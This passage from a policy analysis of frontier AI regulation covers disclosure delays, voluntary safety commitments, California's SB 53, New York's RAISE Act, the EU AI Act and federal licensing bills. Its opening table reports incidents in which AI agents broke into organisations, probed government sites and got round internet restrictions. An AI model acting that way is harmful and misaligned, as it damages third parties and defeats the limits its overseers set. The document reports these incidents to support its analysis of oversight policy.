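| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests that went back to April | Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, so the delay was about three months or more for anything that happened in April | The public |
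| OpenAI agents probed American government websites during the summer | OpenAI disclosed this in late September | The public |
| An OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September | About five days | The public |
| OpenAI agents gained access to an Australian government portal | Months | The Australian government |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack before the company responsible realized it was. The Australian case is more troubling because officials went months without the company's warning that someone else's AI agents had been inside their system. That gave them less chance to look for damage or close the security gap.

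A long delay between an incident and its disclosure doesn't prove that the company hid it, because the company may not have noticed it at first. The fair measure is the time between discovery and disclosure. But outsiders usually know the date of discovery only if the company tells them, and a company that wants to look prompt has a reason to give a later date than the true one.

The law probably required few of these disclosures, if any. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe. An incident in which an agent enters a government website and hurts nobody would probably not count, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. New York's similar duty does not begin until 2027.

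Developers report more regularly on how other people misuse their models. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on malicious users it had blocked, including groups that ran covert propaganda campaigns, and Anthropic publishes similar reports. These reports are among the few public sources of information about a diffuse harm, but they cover only the misuse that the company detected. They are also easier for a company to publish than an account of its own failure, because they show it catching wrongdoers.

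### Willing to comply, or just hard to check?

Developers have a mixed record on promises that are easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework. Eight of 20 signatories missed the deadline for publishing one by at least nine months, although writing a document is far easier than pausing a training run. Most of the leading American developers did publish, so willingness seems to vary a great deal between companies. This record doesn't show that developers ignore their promises or that they can generally be trusted to keep them.

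Much less is known about whether companies have kept the promises that matter most. Wang and colleagues could not tell a company with poor security from one that had good security but did not disclose it. The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had successfully shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities under a 2025 agreement. It did not say which companies had shared what, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them complied in full or one company did nearly all the sharing.

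A pledge to pause is even harder to test. As long as a developer says that its safeguards are adequate, nobody outside can tell whether it would stop if they weren't. Outsiders can first see whether it keeps the pledge when doing so would require a sacrifice, and by then four leading developers had rewritten theirs. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of policies that still promise many safeguards, and OpenAI's shelved release counts against it, but nothing in the policies rules it out.

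Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write more precise commitments, fit them to what each company does, and require evidence that the public can check. For example, a company might have to report publicly, six months after signing, what it had done about each promise and what it would have done without the commitment. This would cost very little and make it much harder to mistake a company's silence for compliance.

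## What do mandatory rules add, and what do they cost?

A developer can decline to make a voluntary promise, or withdraw it later. A legislature can remove both options, but it must still decide what to require. The laws and bills aimed at frontier developers range from a duty to publish a safety framework to a licence that a developer would need before releasing a model.

### California makes developers follow their own frameworks

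California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous abilities, which safeguards it uses, how it protects model weights and how these affect its decision to release a model. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

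The official summary in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* says that a large developer must "write, implement" and publish its framework. The statute itself, *California SB 53* (2025), also lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a company that promises a test there and then skips it has broken the law.

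But under SB 53 the developer decides what to promise. Its framework has to describe its approach to each topic, and no official has to judge whether the approach is good. The company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, with SB 53 already in force, it dropped the pledge to pause from that policy.

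This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but without an agency that could send back a lax set of rules. Another weakness is that a duty to follow a framework can be no clearer than the framework, which the developer writes. This problem arose early, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against such a model misbehaving. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous.

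Legislators also softened the bill before they passed it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Developers send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models. The attack on Hugging Face, the worst incident so far, began with internally used agents, so the public may learn least about the systems that caused it.

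### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Much like SB 53, the act requires safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so the office could update some requirements without waiting for the legislature, which California's law mostly doesn't allow. The office will share enforcement with the Attorney General, according to Davis Polk, another law firm.

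The final version of New York's RAISE Act is weaker than the one the legislature passed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the law no longer contains the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The law keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them.

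Illinois goes further than either state on outside checks. Its SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, so developers will no longer be the only judges of their own compliance. Anthropic supported the measure, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

### Europe can order a model off the market

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator much more power than any of these state laws. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents.

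The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers suitable commitments during talks, the Commission can make them legally binding, much like a consent order. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

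| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the state can enforce it | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2026, with longer for older models |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
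| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

The difference in penalties matters for the developer in the earlier example, which could save $50 million by secretly skipping some tests. A single $1 million penalty would leave it $49 million better off even if the state were certain to catch it. If its revenue were $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to deter the developer if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above about 8 per cent.

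California could count one episode as several violations, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that a violator also risks losing public goodwill. Even so, SB 53's penalty will mainly deter breaches that save a company little money, such as failing to publish a document on time. It would deter a breach that saves a lot only if customers or courts punished that breach too.

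### Testing and licensing before release

A stricter law would require the government to examine a model before its release. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed two versions of this in 2026. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require a developer to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, or $36.5 million a year.

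On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies it as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives its main terms. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and get access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security were in imminent danger. The 30-day deadline would be longer than the one California already sets.

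Warner used a procedure that any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards must also deal with the growing number of state laws. Because one objection was enough, the outcome doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Two weeks earlier, Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican's bill in the same way. That bill would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models but left the decision to use it with the companies, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

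A government can compel testing without requiring a particular result. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would put the Energy Department in charge of tests and fine developers that don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under a licence, the developer would also have to satisfy the regulator that the model was safe enough. China already has something similar for generative AI services open to the public, which must go through a security assessment and registration. But the assessment is largely about content the government considers unacceptable.

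The case for a licence doesn't depend on having excellent tests. Suppose 1 in 50 new frontier models would cause $10 billion of harm, and wrongly blocking a safe one costs the public and its developer $100 million. The regulator's tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models but also fail 10 per cent of safe ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the errors compare:

| Out of 1,000 models | Dangerous (20) | Safe (980) |
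|---|---|---|
| The regulator blocks | 16, preventing $160 billion of harm | 98, at a cost of $9.8 billion |
| The regulator approves | 4, which cause $40 billion of harm | 882 |

About six in seven of the blocked models are safe, so developers would have good reason to complain. The licence is still worthwhile in this example, and would be as long as at least about 1 in 800 models were dangerous. Nobody knows the true share, so people who agree about the quality of today's tests can still disagree about licensing. The calculation assumes that developers stay as careful as before. If they relied on the regulator to find their mistakes, more than four dangerous models could get through.

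### Who could stop a release under the federal proposals?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the outside bodies that assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that didn't comply would face civil or criminal penalties. The act would not require a licence for each model.

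The discussion draft behind it was more specific. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the expected penalty for the developer that saved $50 million by skipping tests would equal its savings after 50 days if the regulator was certain to find the breach, or after 100 days if it had an even chance.

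| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers write plans for severe risks, within federal requirements | The commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warner's September bill | The AI Safety Board | The board would see each model 45 days early and could enforce its standards |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency | Auditors would check a model before release, but a bill would have to say who could block it |
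| Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act | The federal government, through charters and approvals | Federal officials, by refusing to approve a high-risk system |

According to Truthout, Anthropic's draft bill, which also relies on outside evaluators, sets a threshold of 50 deaths for the government to halt a model. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary orders, but officials would need strong evidence about a catastrophe that hadn't happened yet. They would probably have to get most of that evidence from the developer.

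The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would correct the main weakness of SB 53 by having officials decide whether a developer's safety policy is adequate. The government would also need to hire people who can tell a good policy from a bad one.

### Could any of them pass after the elections?

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. In September, Trump wrote that the regulation AI leaders wanted could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January.

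The parties had not agreed on a bill before the elections. Cruz was working on one about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the elections. The FRONTIER Act's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

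By the end of November, Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. The original plan would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build their successors.

Cantwell is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which gives her framework a better chance than most. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, it calls for enforceable NIST standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. But Democrats disagree about licences, charters and liability, and they may have to attach AI rules to a bill the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence budget. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation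 In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

Congress can obtain some information without a new law. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. The companies can refuse for now, but from January the Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas.

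### What does compulsion add?

A law applies to developers that would never volunteer, such as DeepSeek, and to those that break voluntary commitments, such as the companies that promised at Seoul to publish a framework and missed the deadline. EU law also binds companies based elsewhere if they offer their models in the EU.

Mandatory rules can also remove the advantage of being careless. On the Senate floor, Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, asked whether companies approaching record stock market launches would choose to regulate themselves over maximising their value. SB 53 only partly removes that advantage. It can punish a company for breaking its promises, but a careless company can write an undemanding framework and follow it. Only a common minimum would stop that, which is a good reason to prefer Cantwell's NIST standards if NIST can write them.

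No American rule would fully protect developers from foreign competition, one of Cruz's main concerns. A 45-day review would delay every company that wanted to release a model in the United States, but a Chinese developer could still serve other countries in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how close the Chinese developer's models are in capability and how many customers would switch in those 45 days.

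Of the benefits of mandatory rules, the power to block a model is the hardest to achieve through voluntary arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant after the industry's own inspectors had failed to change it. A statute can also make this power more predictable for companies. In August five Democratic senators complained that the administration's treatment of new models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). The government was already intervening through export controls and informal requests, so companies faced a form of compulsion without published conditions or a clear way to appeal.

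Finally, a law can give inspectors a right of access. METR can examine Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, but the auditors in the House draft would have had full access whether or not the company agreed. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If she is right, relying on developers to agree to inspections will become a bigger problem as models improve.

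### What does it cost?

Written thresholds go out of date. Developers keep getting more ability from the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may soon match one above that threshold today. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Revenue is a poor substitute for computing power as a threshold, because a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York.

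A bill text published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) avoids both measures. It covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety. That definition should last much longer. But a developer may not know whether the bill covers its model until someone has tested it, and may then disagree with the regulator about the result.

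Public expertise is scarce, and a strict law needs more of it. The House draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which is less than a tenth of what FINRA spends on supervising brokers. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to supervise, so the sum might be enough for inspections. It is harder to say whether money alone could attract people able to assess a new model and challenge the companies' own experts. The FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still didn't understand the software on the 737 MAX.

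Compliance also costs small developers a larger share of their revenue. A $10 million compliance department would take 2 per cent of revenue at a developer with sales of $500 million, but only 0.05 per cent at one with sales of $20 billion. Exempting companies below a certain size reduces this burden, but it might give a company approaching the threshold a reason to delay growing past it.

Large developers' motives for supporting regulation are therefore unclear. In June Sam Altman was promoting a plan in Congress that included compulsory review of models, and OpenAI wanted federal law to build on the states' measures. The company may fear what it is building, or it may expect the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. A single federal law would also spare it from dealing with dozens of state laws.

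Critics of particular bills raise narrower objections. ArcaMax reports that NetChoice, an industry group, generally supported the House draft but said its "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets. Rand Paul worried that a broad kill switch rule would cover medical software. Legislators can address much of this by restricting what auditors may do with secrets and limiting the law to frontier models. But detailed drafting takes time, and legislators can't easily correct it later.

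A mandatory rule can also produce paperwork instead of safety. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks are often vague already, and SB 53's duty to publish one may only encourage more cautious wording, because the Attorney General can now enforce every precise promise. The law might make developers more honest about modest commitments while discouraging ambitious ones.

### Which parts should a law compel?

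Mandatory regimes also rely on private standards. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they draw on national and international standards and industry best practices, and then enforces what they write. The EU's Act states broad duties, but its code of practice leaves each signatory to define which risks are acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would write the plans that their auditors checked. According to Roll Call, even Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who wanted to get a process started, suggested asking the industry which "self-imposed" rules it could operate within, perhaps with some form of certification.

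Legislators can therefore require some parts of safety work and leave others to the companies. Officials would need to know much more to enforce some parts than others.

| What the law compels | What an official must be able to judge | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Whether the document exists and covers the right topics | SB 53 |
| Following it | Whether the company did what it said | SB 53 |
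| Reporting incidents | Whether an event meets the definition | RAISE Act |
| Hiring an outside auditor | Whether the auditor is competent and independent | Illinois SB 315 |
| Reducing risks to a safe enough level | How dangerous the model is and what would help | EU AI Act |
| Getting approval before release | The same, before anyone has used the model widely | National AI Charter Act |

A government with few experts can enforce the first three duties well if it has access to the company's records. It could start with them before it knows what a safe model looks like. Officials would then see which safeguards failed and how often, which would give them some of the knowledge that the harder duties require. The danger is that a legislature stops there, and a company can comply by faithfully following a bad framework.

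A government can create an emergency power to halt a model before it builds a full licensing system. The commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act would apply only to an imminent catastrophe, so officials would not have to approve dozens of ordinary releases. But they could use the power in time only if incident reports and auditors' findings reached them quickly.

The American laws and bills with numerical thresholds also leave out most diffuse harm. For example, a model that floods an election with false claims causes no deaths or measurable property damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but officials will find such harm hard to prove.

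Requiring developers to report information might be more useful here than requiring a level of safety. Researchers could tell that Responsible Care had failed to reduce pollution because a separate law required factories to report their toxic emissions. A legislature could similarly require large developers to count the fraud and propaganda campaigns they find on their services, and to let auditors check how hard they looked. Developers would need a common way of counting, and a company that searched more carefully would at first look worse than its rivals.
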